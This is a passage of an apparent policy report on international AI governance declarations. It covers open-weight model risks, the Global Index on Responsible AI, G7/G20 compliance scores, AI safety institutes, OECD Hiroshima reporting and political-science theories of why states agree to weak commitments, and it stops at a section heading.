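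Safety is the main drawback of open-weight models. A user with modest skills can retrain one to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop this. The United Nations panel rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and as "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones. Testing before release matters more for an open model because nobody can withdraw it afterwards. People can also modify it in any country, so states without a frontier developer would have modifications to police. A declaration on open models could therefore place a greater burden on adopter states than one on closed models.

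Export controls don't solve this problem. In June, CEPA expected Chinese systems to match Fable 5 within months. Many of those systems have fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and American controls don't apply to them. If CEPA is right, banning a closed American model mainly pushes foreign users towards models that are harder to control.

Some governments suspect that adopting Chinese models would only replace one dependence with another. For *Token diplomacy*, Capelouto (2026) spoke to officials in Geneva who were wary of these models because the developers have not disclosed their training data and studies have found that some answers on sensitive topics follow Beijing's line. An economic agency that used such a model to study Taiwan's chip industry might get a slanted answer without noticing. Other governments, including Singapore's, are less worried, and users can retrain an open model to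 change how it answers.

Cameroon is using an IBM mainframe to test a small model for civil servants that was trained on the government's own data. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans. Tanzania is developing its own model, which local start-ups can build on with either Chinese or American AI. If one supplier withdraws, the other is still available, but Tanzania needs at least one of them.

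## What governments did after signing

The widest record of what governments did after endorsing a declaration is the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose second edition came out in 2026. Its publisher, the South African think tank Global Center on AI Governance, hired a local expert in each of 135 countries, and they gathered more than 68,000 data points, according to the center's press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The data run from November 2023, the month of the first AI summit, at Bletchley, to September 2025, so they don't cover anything governments did after New Delhi or Chapel Hill.

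### How the Index measures conduct

On each of 17 policy topics, such as transparency, children's rights or public procurement, the experts looked for a framework, meaning a law, strategy, guideline or draft from the national government. They also looked for action, such as a regulator, a budget or a training course. The 135 countries and 17 topics make 2,295 pairs of country and topic. Governments had frameworks for 42% of these pairs, not counting drafts.

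The Index counts an international text only where it binds a country domestically. Rwanda, for example, gets no points for signing the Seoul statement. The Index therefore measures a government's conduct separately from its participation in international declarations.

The experts' findings on AI policy make up 60% of a country's score. Another 30% comes from existing data on what the Index calls enabling conditions, such as the rule of law, data protection and internet access, and 10% comes from the work of civil society groups. New Zealand and Nigeria both score about 46 out of 100, but Nigeria scores higher on AI policy (51 to 30) and New Zealand scores higher on enabling conditions (84 to 42). Countries in the Global North average 55 points and those in the Global South 27. Part of that difference would remain even if all governments had the same AI policies, because rich countries usually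 have better courts and internet networks.

The Index scores governments against a human rights standard, which affects how the two leading AI states compare. The United States and China both score about 51 for AI policy, but the United States is ten points ahead overall, mainly because China scores much lower on enabling conditions, which include a measure of democracy. The Index also deducts up to 10% when there is credible evidence that a government has used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to rights, such as mass biometric surveillance. The published formula implies that China lost the full 10% and the United States 7%.

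The Index grades China at least partly on an agenda that China has accepted. Its indicators are based on commitments that include UNESCO's recommendation and the OECD principles. China belongs to UNESCO, and in 2019 it supported the G20's version of the OECD text, which included the phrase "democratic values".

A better objection is that the declarations cover more than rights. None of the Index's 17 topics is about affordable access to compute, a main theme in New Delhi. The Index also does not assess what AI companies do, so it can't show whether anyone tested frontier models as Bletchley's endorsers wanted.

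The experts also relied on public evidence, so secretive governments can look better or worse than they are. They found unacceptable uses of AI in 35 countries. The list includes Canada and Uruguay but not Turkmenistan, probably because journalists and courts in the first two countries can uncover such uses.

### From framework to action

At least 126 of the 135 governments had some policy or initiative on responsible AI (another passage in the Index's report gives 128, without explaining the difference). Only 104 of them had adopted a framework, and the rest had drafts or stand-alone activities.

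Where a framework covered a topic, the experts found evidence that the government had acted on it in 55% of cases (66% in the North and 45% in the South). The bar for action was low, since holding one seminar on a topic would count just as hiring inspectors would. Of the 104 countries with frameworks, 70 had run training courses or workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring results.

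The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025), which uses a different index, similarly reports that high-income countries are more than 40 percentage points ahead of middle-income ones in their capacity to implement regulation.

Governments acted much more on some subjects than on others:

| Topic | Countries with an adopted framework | Countries where the government took some action |
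|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | 58% | 28% |
| AI literacy | 53% | 64% |
| Safety and security | 51% | 36% |
| Redress for people harmed by AI | 43% | 24% |
| Protection of workers | 29% | 22% |
| AI's environmental impact | 27% | 21% |
| Disclosure of the government's own algorithms | 18% | 16% |

AI literacy is the only subject in the table on which more governments had acted than had a framework. Training is popular and fairly cheap, and no industry opposes it. In Africa, the Global Center on AI Governance found action on about 66% of the frameworks for labour and skills but only 20% of those for ethics and sustainability. The African governments that asked for capacity-building in Geneva in 2026 had evidently already been doing some of it at home.

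More countries cover transparency than any other topic, but governments usually require it of others rather than of themselves. In the same country, a bank's customer may have a right to an explanation while someone refused welfare benefits can't find out that an algorithm was involved. Canada and the Netherlands are exceptions and keep public registers of the algorithms their governments use.

### How much of it is law

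In the North, 58% of covered cases rest on binding rules, compared with 22% in the South. The Index's report gives two counts of recent non-binding frameworks. The first is 150 out of 197 frameworks that governments approved between November 2023 and September 2025. The second, 164 out of 215, appears in the summary and the press release, where the only description is "recent". It may include drafts or use slightly different dates. By either count, 76% of the new frameworks create no legal duty.

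The EU's AI Act produced most of the growth in binding rules, accounting for 51 of the 76 gains in enforceability that the Index recorded between its two editions. The Index counted the Act separately for each of the 21 EU countries studied, on as many as ten topics. All the countries of the Global South together accounted for nine gains.

The nine gains probably do not include every new binding rule. A Peruvian decree of September 2025 has binding provisions on 13 topics, including a ban on manipulative AI and a duty to assess how high-risk systems affect human rights. "Gain" may therefore mean that a country replaced a non-binding framework with a binding one.

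Even a binding law may not yet have changed anything. The AI Act takes effect in stages, and its main duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in September 2025. The Index could record the law, but not whether employers or hospitals had begun to obey it.

### Why governments are both converging and diverging

Since the Index's first edition, the average Southern country has added fewer topics than the average Northern one. Southern countries make up 73% of the countries in the Index but account for 66% of the newly covered cases (203 of 306). The Index's report describes Southern countries as having driven much of the expansion, and the number of topics they cover grew faster, by 83% compared with 35% for Northern countries. Those growth rates suggest more convergence than the average gains per country do.

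The last two rows of this table are rough estimates, which multiply the average number of topics by the shares that are binding or show evidence of action:

| Average topics per country, out of 17 | North | South | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, first edition | 8.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Covered, second edition | 11.1 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Covered by binding rules, second edition | 6.4 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
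| Covered and acted on, second edition | 7.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |

The ratio of Northern to Southern topic coverage fell from 3.3 to 2.4, while the gap grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4. Southern countries nearly doubled their coverage, a larger percentage increase than in the North, so the ratio fell. But the gap grew because they had started from only 2.5 topics and added about two, while Northern countries added about three.

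Governance appears to be converging when measured by the ratio and diverging when measured by the gap. The ratio better shows whether late starters have begun to act. They clearly have, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that national AI strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. The gap better shows how many protections a person in a typical Southern country lacks compared with a person in the North.

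The gap will probably narrow eventually even if Southern countries do not speed up, because Northern countries cannot cover more than 17 topics. The third row matters more for conduct. It shows that a typical Northern country has binding rules on about six topics and a typical Southern country on about one. Counting all frameworks equally therefore makes the two groups look more alike than their laws are.

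Governments that signed the same declarations have acted differently since. France, Japan, South Korea, India, Kenya and Rwanda endorsed all four widely endorsed summit texts, from Bletchley to New Delhi, but their AI policy scores range from 73 for France to 28 for Rwanda. Norway, which has the highest overall score in the Index, was not at Bletchley.

Governments also prioritize different subjects. The Index found only two topics, transparency and safety, that all regions prioritize to a similar degree. About 30 countries have adopted their first safety framework since the Index's first edition, even though the summit declarations were dropping the word "safety" in roughly the same years. However, the national frameworks mostly concern reliability and security against attack, not the dangers of frontier models that worried governments at Bletchley.

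### Compliance scores

The G7 and G20 Research Groups at the University of Toronto assess a narrower question, whether members did what their leaders promised at a particular summit. The G7 group has published compliance reports every year since 1996. Its analysts choose some of a summit's commitments, collect public evidence of what each member did before the next summit, and score the member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. They convert the average to a percentage, with −1 as 0%, 0 as 50% and +1 as 100%.

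The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gave all 20 members 100% for their AI commitment, but leaders had only promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". A government can keep a promise to hold discussions even if they achieve nothing. South Africa and Mexico received full marks, although they score 11 and 16 out of 100 for AI policy in the Global Index.

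A year later, the G20 Research Group assessed what members had done on a more demanding subject, the transparency of digital platforms. At the interim assessment, only five of 21 members had complied fully, 13 had complied partly and three had not complied at all, which gave a score of 55%. By the final assessment, 13 had complied fully and the score was 79%, above the 70% average for the 13 commitments in the group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*.

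*G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) reports that G7 members' compliance with their commitments on AI and related technologies has averaged 74% over the years, and was 91% for those made at the 2025 summit. The United States scored 84% for 2025. John Kirton, who directs the group that produces the scores, interprets them favourably and calls the G7 a "proven performer" on AI.

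Nancy Scott, in *G7 France*, counts 70 commitments on AI, quantum computing and digital technology at the 2025 summit, about two thirds of them on AI. The researchers assessed six digital commitments from that summit, and the long-run average of 74% is based on 22 commitments. If the researchers tend to choose the clearest or most important promises, that average may not hold for the vague ones, which make up much of any declaration.

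Scores also cluster near the top. The G7 Research Group scored 20 commitments from the 2024 G7 summit, giving six of them 100% and ten 94%. Scores this high do little to distinguish a government that changed its policy from one that carried on as before.

The group has tried to address some of these problems. In 2020 its parent programme, the Global Governance Program, added sections on "pre-compliance" and on the depth of a government's action to its *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments*. Outside critics have asked whether the scores match other measures of performance. Kirchner, in *The G20 and Global Governance*, compares the scores with proxy measures and argues that the G20 uses up scarce political and diplomatic capital, sometimes to the detriment of the goals it is supposed to serve.

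The Toronto scores are still useful because they tie an action to a particular promise and year, which the Global Index does not. They are best for identifying promises that members clearly did not keep. For example, the G7 Research Group gave a 2025 commitment on a roadmap for critical minerals only 31%, which is low even if the marking was generous.

### The safety institutes and their network

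Britain and the United States both announced an AI safety institute in the week of the Bletchley summit, to test advanced models and research testing methods. Japan, Singapore, Canada and others followed. In Seoul, leaders promised to create or expand such institutes, and an international network launched in November 2024. The AI Security Institute (2026), the British member, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

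Nine of the ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had signed the Seoul leaders' declaration, and the tenth, Kenya, had signed the ministers' statement. No other declaration on frontier AI has led so directly to governments setting up staffed offices. But the network's membership has not grown since it began, while the number of states endorsing the summit texts has more than tripled. Running an institute requires money and specialists, unlike signing a declaration. China and India have never been members.

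The British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reports that the network did the same in December, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change, which followed a meeting in San Diego, as a new focus on long-term priorities. It also announces that Britain will coordinate the network.

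The new name may have kept the network going, though some critics might see it as a retreat. Despite its opposition to global governance, the American government remained a member of a group that compares methods for testing models. In 2026, the members published joint guidance on evaluation practice. They can agree on how to measure a model's abilities even if they disagree about what a government should do when the result is alarming.

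The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence. More than 100 experts guided its second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. This group is wider than the network's membership, probably because nominating an expert costs a government much less than founding an institute.

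### The Hiroshima reports

In the Hiroshima Process, the G7 wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Governments then gave the OECD the task of finding out whether developers followed it, and the OECD launched a public reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer questions about how they assess risks, handle incidents and share information, and the OECD publishes the answers.

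Take-up of the OECD's reporting framework has grown unevenly. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists 13 companies that committed at the launch to report. The first published round contained reports from 19 organisations, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and a later analysis by Perset and Fialho Esposito covers 20. In May 2026, the OECD released a second version with a simpler process for small firms, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it.

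The OECD's list of pledges (2026) includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as a preparatory school, the Paris transport operator RATP and many small firms that use AI but do not train frontier models. Three of the 13 companies from the launch (Anthropic, Google and NTT) are not on it. They may have joined since, because the OECD accepts reports at any time, and a missing pledge doesn't mean that a company has stopped managing risk. Still, the code is about advanced models, so although the total grew, a report from a school does not make up for the absence of Anthropic and Google, two leading frontier developers.

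The reports are also hard to check. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge and reports again every 12 months. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that appearing on the list does not mean the OECD has endorsed or certified an organisation. Brookings found that companies got some benefit from writing the reports, both internally and in dealing with others, but that the reports were hard to compare because companies could answer in their own way. It was also unclear who was meant to read them.

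Companies made a similar pledge in Seoul, promising to publish frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit. The ITU cites a civil society tracker that found six firms had fully met their commitments by the deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The Hiroshima framework has no comparable outside assessment, so the number of reports does not show how many companies follow the code.

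### Would governments have acted anyway?

None of these measures shows that declarations cause action. A government that signs a declaration and later passes a law may have been persuaded by the declaration, may have already planned the law, or may have done both in response to something else.

Several governments began acting before they signed a declaration. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's recommendation and two and a half years before the Bletchley Declaration. The Act, which accounts for two thirds of the recorded gains in enforceability, therefore can't have originated in either text, although later declarations may have influenced its details. Ethiopia adopted a data protection law in 2024 that lets people contest fully automated decisions, and Bangladesh criminalised some harmful uses of AI in 2025, before either country endorsed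 its first summit declaration in New Delhi in 2026.

Countries did not need to sign the Bletchley Declaration to adopt a framework on AI safety. Of the 30 countries that recently adopted their first such framework, nine are EU members covered by the AI Act. Of the other 21, only Chile, China and Nigeria endorsed the declaration at the 2023 summit. The remaining 18, including Peru, Pakistan and Qatar, did not, although one of them, New Zealand, endorsed it in October 2024. The declaration may still have had some influence. Many of its endorsers already had safety frameworks and so could not adopt a first one, and officials in Peru may have read the declaration even though their country never signed it.

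The arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022, a year before Bletchley, is a likely common cause, since it gave governments everywhere a reason both to attend summits and to write rules. The timing of the Index makes this hard to separate from the effect of the declarations. Its first edition covers November 2021 to November 2023, according to IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results*. Comparing the two editions therefore roughly compares conduct before and after Bletchley, but it just as much compares the early and later years of the chatbot boom.

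The effect of UNESCO's recommendation is hard to measure because nearly every state adopted it, leaving hardly any others for comparison. Both editions of the Index also cover only the period after its adoption.

Statistical work on the G20 gives some support to the idea that declarations matter. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* finds that members are more likely to keep promises when leaders use highly binding language and when ministers meet on the subject, even after allowing for national income and differences between years. But leaders may choose firm language for promises they already intend to keep, as ministers seem to have done in Chapel Hill, and that intention would then explain both the wording and the action. Kirton and Cormier (2015), in *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments*, acknowledged that decades of research had produced "little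 consensus" on why G7 members comply.

The best evidence that a declaration had an effect comes from tracing one promise through official documents. For the Hiroshima reports, that record is nearly complete. G7 leaders issued the code in 2023, and in Trento in March 2024 their ministers called for ways to monitor it. A G7 working group then asked the OECD to develop them, as the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) recounts. Leaders backed the plan at their summit in Apulia, the OECD ran a pilot, and the reporting framework opened in February 2025. Without the G7 texts, the OECD would have had neither a code to monitor nor a request to do so. The *International AI Safety Report* can be traced to Bletchley in much the same way.

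The reporting framework, the scientific review and the network of institutes are joint products that no government could have made alone. Declarations are a good way to start such projects because governments need to agree on who does the work. It is much harder to show that declarations caused action inside a country, where a parliament can pass an AI law whether or not its ministers have been to a summit. Britain, for example, had already decided to build up its own expertise and had a taskforce on frontier AI before Bletchley. It turned the taskforce into the safety institute, though the declaration may have given the institute partners abroad.

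Declarations could also affect what governments write into a law without affecting whether they write one. An official drafting a first AI strategy may copy a list of principles from the OECD or UNESCO to save time. The declaration would then have influenced the strategy, and the Index would record new coverage of several topics. Whether the government acts on the strategy depends on staff, money and political interest at home, and the low rate of action in the South suggests that these are often lacking. Some governments may also adopt such texts mainly for appearance, as theorists of international institutions have discussed in other fields.

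The third edition of the Index will cover October 2025 to September 2027 and could allow a better test. Researchers could match developing countries that endorsed their first summit text in New Delhi with similar countries that did not endorse it, and compare how much each group changed after February 2026. If both groups had been changing at the same rate before then and the endorsers changed faster afterward, the declaration would be a plausible cause. The comparison would still need care, because the governments most interested in AI were probably also the most likely to send a minister to New Delhi.

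## Theories of agreement among unequal states

Long before governments wrote declarations on AI, scholars of fisheries, tariffs, pollution and schools studied why states agree to so little, why they mostly keep the promises they make, and why they copy policies they can't carry out. Most of their theories suggest that AI declarations would be weak, but they differ on whether a weak declaration leads to anything stronger.

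### The least willing state

In a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal argued that when a measure needs the consent of every significant party, and each judges it purely on its merits, they will go only as far as the least enthusiastic party accepts. This is the law of the least ambitious programme. Hovi and Sprinz write in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that the law assumes that decisions require unanimity, that states choose by the consequences they expect, and that each state cares only about its own gains.

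For AI, the law predicts that a consensus text will be no firmer on any subject than its most reluctant signatory wants. The G20's ministerial texts of September 2026 fit this prediction well, since they omit the environment and the UN, on which the United States was reluctant. The Paris statement fits less well because 58 states went ahead without the United States.

In Underdal's 1998 account, only pivotal parties, those an agreement can't do without, have a veto. Hovi and Sprinz point out that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect without the United States. Governments could also set up an AI training network without American participation, but a duty to test frontier models would achieve little if it did not apply to American companies.

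### An invented example

Suppose five groups of states, A to E, are negotiating one rule on testing frontier models. On a strictness scale from 0 to 10, they accept rules up to 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 respectively. If all five must agree, the strictest possible rule is 2. If the others leave out A, the remaining four can agree on 3. If a transfer of money or technology persuades A and B to accept 5, all five can agree on 5.

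Leaving out A looks like a modest improvement, but the result depends on who builds the models. Suppose A builds 80% of them and the other groups 5% each. Multiplying strictness by the members' share of models gives a rough measure of what each agreement achieves:

| Agreement | Members | Strictness | Members' share of models | Strictness × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | A to E | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
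| A left out | B to E | 3 | 20% | 0.6 |
| Transfer to A and B | A to E | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |

The stricter rule without A achieves less than a third as much as the weak universal rule. If *s* is A's share of models, leaving A out is better only when 3 × (1 − *s*) is greater than 2, which means A builds less than a third of the models. If A would test to level 1 without any agreement, the threshold rises to a half.

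The model assumes that strictness is a single scale, that groups reveal their true limits and keep their promises, and that a group's limit does not depend on who else joins. In practice, C might accept 5 only if A's companies face the same rule, because otherwise C's companies would bear a cost that their main competitors avoid. Leaving A out could then lower C's limit. The other groups could also raise A's limit by refusing to buy its untested AI models, but only if they could manage without them. Limits also change over time. The United States supported supervisory bodies for AI in Seoul in 2024 and argued against new ones two years later.

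The transfer gives the best result, but it is harder to arrange for AI than the table suggests. Rich states can pay poor ones to accept a duty on hospitals that use AI, because poor states are reluctant mainly over the cost. But the state reluctant to accept testing of frontier models may be the richest one in the negotiations. The others would have to offer it something besides money, such as secure supplies of chip-making machines or access to their markets.

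### When unanimity protects strict rules

Hovi and Sprinz's more general objection is that unanimity doesn't always favour the least ambitious party. It also protects existing rules against their opponents. In 1996 and 1997, Britain led a group of governments that wanted to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice. This required unanimous consent, so the governments that liked those powers could block the change.

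If governments amended one standing AI declaration by consensus, a single government could stop the others from deleting a clause it valued. AI declarations mostly lack this protection because each one is a new text. For example, G20 ministers could leave human rights out in 2026 without repealing the 2019 principles.

The order in which texts are proposed can also affect which one states adopt. Suppose two states would each rather accept either a strict text or a mild one than have no text. If the chair proposes the strict text first, the less ambitious state can safely veto it, knowing that the other will then accept the mild one. If the mild text comes first, the more ambitious state can veto it and get the strict one. The hosts of AI summits run the drafting, so they have some influence even over a very reluctant state.

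### Promises that are easy to keep

Underdal's law is about what states will sign, and whether they comply is a separate question. High compliance can be misleading. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, imagine a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts. The orchestras in one district have cut rehearsals by 75% but make as few mistakes as those in the other, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

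Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements create a greater temptation to cheat. In their model, two states each start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. As the cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the threatened retaliation must last longer. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

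This helps explain why G20 members could get full marks for keeping a promise to discuss AI governance. A promise to delay each frontier model for a month of outside testing would be much deeper. A government that let its companies skip the testing while rivals waited could gain a lead, and no AI declaration penalizes this. The theory predicts that without penalties, governments will either avoid such promises or break them.

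Downs and colleagues argued against what they call the managerial school, which includes the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. That school holds that states seldom break agreements on purpose, and that they usually fail to comply because the text is ambiguous, they lack capacity, or social and economic conditions change. It recommends assistance, openness and better ways to settle disputes. Both sides may be right about different states. If Malawi failed to test the AI in its hospitals, it would probably need engineers more than punishment, but engineers would not help if a leading AI state had decided that testing cost its companies too much.

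Depth is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the agreement. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices, domestic political change and new ideas have done more for cooperation than all efforts at enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A cheap and reliable way to test models might therefore do more for a testing rule than any penalty, because governments would gain less by breaking the rule.

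### Why governments prefer soft law

In 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal offered a more favourable account of legally weak agreements. According to *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010), Abbott and Snidal grade agreements on three dimensions: how far they oblige states, how precise they are, and how much authority they delegate to a third party to interpret and apply them. An agreement is hard if it is strong on all three and soft if it is weak on at least one.

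AI texts differ in how binding they are, how detailed they are, and how much they delegate to other bodies. The EU's AI Act is binding and detailed, and regulators and courts apply it. The G7's Hiroshima code is voluntary but delegates a small role to the OECD. The Carolina Principles are soft on all three dimensions. Governments can therefore harden an agreement in stages, for example by adding a reporting system years before they consider a treaty.

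Abbott and Snidal expect states to choose soft law when there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, ratification at home would be difficult, the subject is politically charged, or costs and benefits fall unevenly. All five conditions hold for AI. Some soft agreements are a step toward hard law, but Abbott and Snidal think soft law is often preferable in its own right.

Defenders of soft law also argue that states promise more when they don't fear enforcement. That contradicts Downs and colleagues, who think deep promises require the threat of punishment. The Bletchley Declaration gives the defenders some support, since governments that might have refused a treaty were willing to warn of catastrophic harm. But a warning requires little change in conduct, so it is shallow in Downs's sense even when its wording is ambitious.

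Shaffer and Pollack argue that states sometimes use hard and soft law to undermine each other, which this literature misses because it treats the two only as alternatives or partners. Their main example is the US-EU dispute over genetically modified food, in which each side promoted rules and forums that favoured its position. They expect soft law to support hard law when powerful states agree, and to work against it when those states disagree over who should bear the costs.

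The Carolina Principles could become an example of this. An American negotiator could cite the clause on existing sectoral rules to argue that the AI Act goes too far, and the EU could respond by citing the text's qualifier about applicable legal frameworks. If Shaffer and Pollack are right, such texts should get harder to negotiate as they gain influence, because governments will bargain over each phrase as if it were law.

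### Copying a model without practising it

The theories so far assume that governments know what they want and bargain for it. In *World Society and the Nation-State*, the sociologists Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) instead ask why countries with very different economies and traditions have strikingly similar ministries, school systems and constitutions. They imagine explorers finding an unknown society on a remote island. In their view, it would soon have a government with the usual departments, a seat at the UN, standard economic statistics and a development plan. International organisations and experts would supply the models, and the islanders would adopt them because a proper state is expected to have these things.

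The islanders would find it much easier to create a ministry of education than to run good schools. Meyer and colleagues call this gap between form and practice decoupling, and they expect it to be widest in poor countries. Governments also tend to respond to failed plans by making more plans. If the same holds for AI, national strategies should spread quickly and look alike, while action should lag most where money and staff are short. The Global Index on Responsible AI found roughly this pattern, though a lack of money alone would produce much the same gap.

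In the 1950s, UNESCO's statisticians chose to report school enrolment in blocks of six, three and three years. Many countries later organised their schools that way, generally without asking whether it suited them. Governments could similarly start writing AI frameworks to fit the topics counted by an index of those frameworks.

This approach gives little attention to who writes the models. Shaffer and Pollack complain of a tendency to treat international standard-setting as a technical matter in which power matters little, and cite as an example a chapter co-written by John Boli, one of Meyer's co-authors. The AI declarations support that complaint. Human rights are among the best-established parts of the world culture that Meyer and colleagues describe, so their theory implies that the phrase "human rights" should survive from text to text. But the phrase disappeared from the declarations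 that the United States endorsed in 2026, and bargaining explains that change better than culture does.

### Agreeing without shared reasons

States can also agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. His *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how judges who can't agree on a principle often settle the case on narrower, more specific grounds. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreement on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech", which helps people write a constitution, from agreement on a particular practice, which helps them live under it.

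AI declarations are mostly agreements on abstract phrases. Governments accept "trustworthy AI" but disagree about what it requires. The AI safety institutes' joint guidance on evaluating models comes closer to agreement on a practice. American and European officials could use the same test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, though the Americans might want it on security grounds and the Europeans to protect the public's rights.

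*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which parties agree on practical measures despite disagreeing on underlying principles, to AI policy. It recommends such agreements between researchers concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with the long-term dangers of advanced AI. The two conditions it sets are that the underlying disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and that both sides want to address an urgent practical problem. It also counts the Universal Declaration of Human Rights among the achievements such agreements made possible.

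Extending their proposal from researchers to states takes some care. Stix and Maas assume that both groups of researchers want AI policy to be responsible and ethical, and that they will have more influence if they act together, whereas the United States and China may each want the other to have less influence. Agreement without shared reasons works when the dispute is about reasons, but it helps much less when the dispute is over who gets advanced chips, because any specific decision helps one side and harms the other.

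### One central institution or many

If agreement is this difficult, it matters whether governments seek it through one institution or several. Natorski cites a review by Maas and Villalobos (2023) that mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions, with functions ranging from building scientific consensus to enforcement and sharing benefits. Natorski also describes a plan by Ho and colleagues for four separate bodies. On proposals to adapt existing institutions, Natorski cites Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), who have written on whether AI governance should be centralised.

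The case for a central institution is partly practical. A small state can send a delegation to one body more easily than to ten. A central body could also keep one standing text, so that governments could no longer drop a principle by drafting a new declaration elsewhere. And it would limit forum shopping, in which a state takes an issue to whichever body favours its position. Shaffer and Pollack find that weaker states do this too, but that powerful states have more resources for it and can play smaller countries off against each other in bilateral talks.

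However, a central body that needs consensus gives its least willing pivotal member a veto over everything. Small groups can avoid this. Downs and colleagues suggest that groups may cooperate deeply by excluding states that would often need to break the rules, though they say they don't know whether states must choose between breadth and depth. A group without the main frontier developers would still have the problem in the invented example.

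Turobov and colleagues prefer several regional forums because members face different problems. The African Union emphasises control over data to prevent "digital colonialism", while APEC wants data to cross borders freely to support trade, so a single rule would suit one of them badly. Turobov and colleagues also see help with capacity as a way to get members to comply without sanctions. That may work for training and public services, but it would not remove a frontier developer's incentive to skip a test.

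A central body can operate without consensus. Hovi and Sprinz note that the UN General Assembly can decide by majority vote, as it did when it appointed its scientific panel on AI over American opposition. But the panel has no power over American companies, so the vote required nothing of them. A majority can probably create shared evidence or a training programme without the leading states' consent, but it can't make those states carry out a rule they reject. This favours a mixed arrangement in which universal bodies handle evidence and training, while a smaller group that includes the United States and China sets duties for frontier developers. Such a group would be faster, but adopter states would have to accept rules they had no part in writing.

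### First step or substitute

A weak universal text may be a first step towards a stronger one, or it may reduce the pressure to negotiate one. Abbott and Snidal give the most hopeful account. In later work they described three paths to stronger cooperation: a framework treaty that becomes more precise, a small agreement that gains members, and a voluntary text that becomes binding. Constructivists, who think interaction can change what states want, add that officials who meet regularly learn from each other and may come to share norms.

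Downs and colleagues are more sceptical. Agreement on an easy promise is little evidence that states can keep a hard one, because the temptation to cheat grows as promises get harder. Decoupling is another reason for doubt, since a government that has signed a declaration and published a strategy already looks responsible. Underdal's law is compatible with either view, and implies that the text will become stronger only if the least willing pivotal state changes its mind or others persuade, pay or pressure it.

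These accounts lead to different expectations about what governments do next:

| Observation | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| A later text keeps an earlier promise and adds a deadline, an amount of money or an outside check | First step |
| Governments accept a penalty for breaking a promise that had been voluntary | First step |
| Countries with AI strategies act on a growing share of what they contain | First step |
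| A government cites a declaration it has signed as a reason to reject a stricter proposal | Substitute |
| Support for a stricter proposal falls after governments sign a weaker text | Substitute |
| Countries keep rewriting their strategies while action stays flat | Substitute |

The table omits high compliance because it is consistent with both answers when promises are easy to keep. A temporary fall in compliance could even be a good sign if it happened because governments were attempting harder commitments.

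So far the evidence differs by subject. The Hiroshima code looks like a first step because it gained a reporting system. Bletchley has not yet been a first step on the dangers of frontier models, because summit texts on that subject have become weaker since then, but that doesn't make it a substitute. Evidence of substitution would be a government that was ready to go further but stopped because it already had a declaration. The change of administration in Washington is a simpler explanation for the weaker texts.

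Algeria, Eswatini and Luxembourg were among the governments that asked for binding rules in Geneva in July 2026. If these governments endorse a voluntary text at the next AI summit in June 2027 and then stop asking for binding rules, that would be some evidence that voluntary texts substitute for binding ones, especially if similar governments that did not endorse the text keep asking. If they use the text to recruit partners for a binding agreement, it would look more like a first step toward one.

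## How declarations could become shared commitments

Governments have turned loose international texts into firm duties before, including on ozone and data protection. They have also tried and failed, and the best-known case is forests.

### Three precedents

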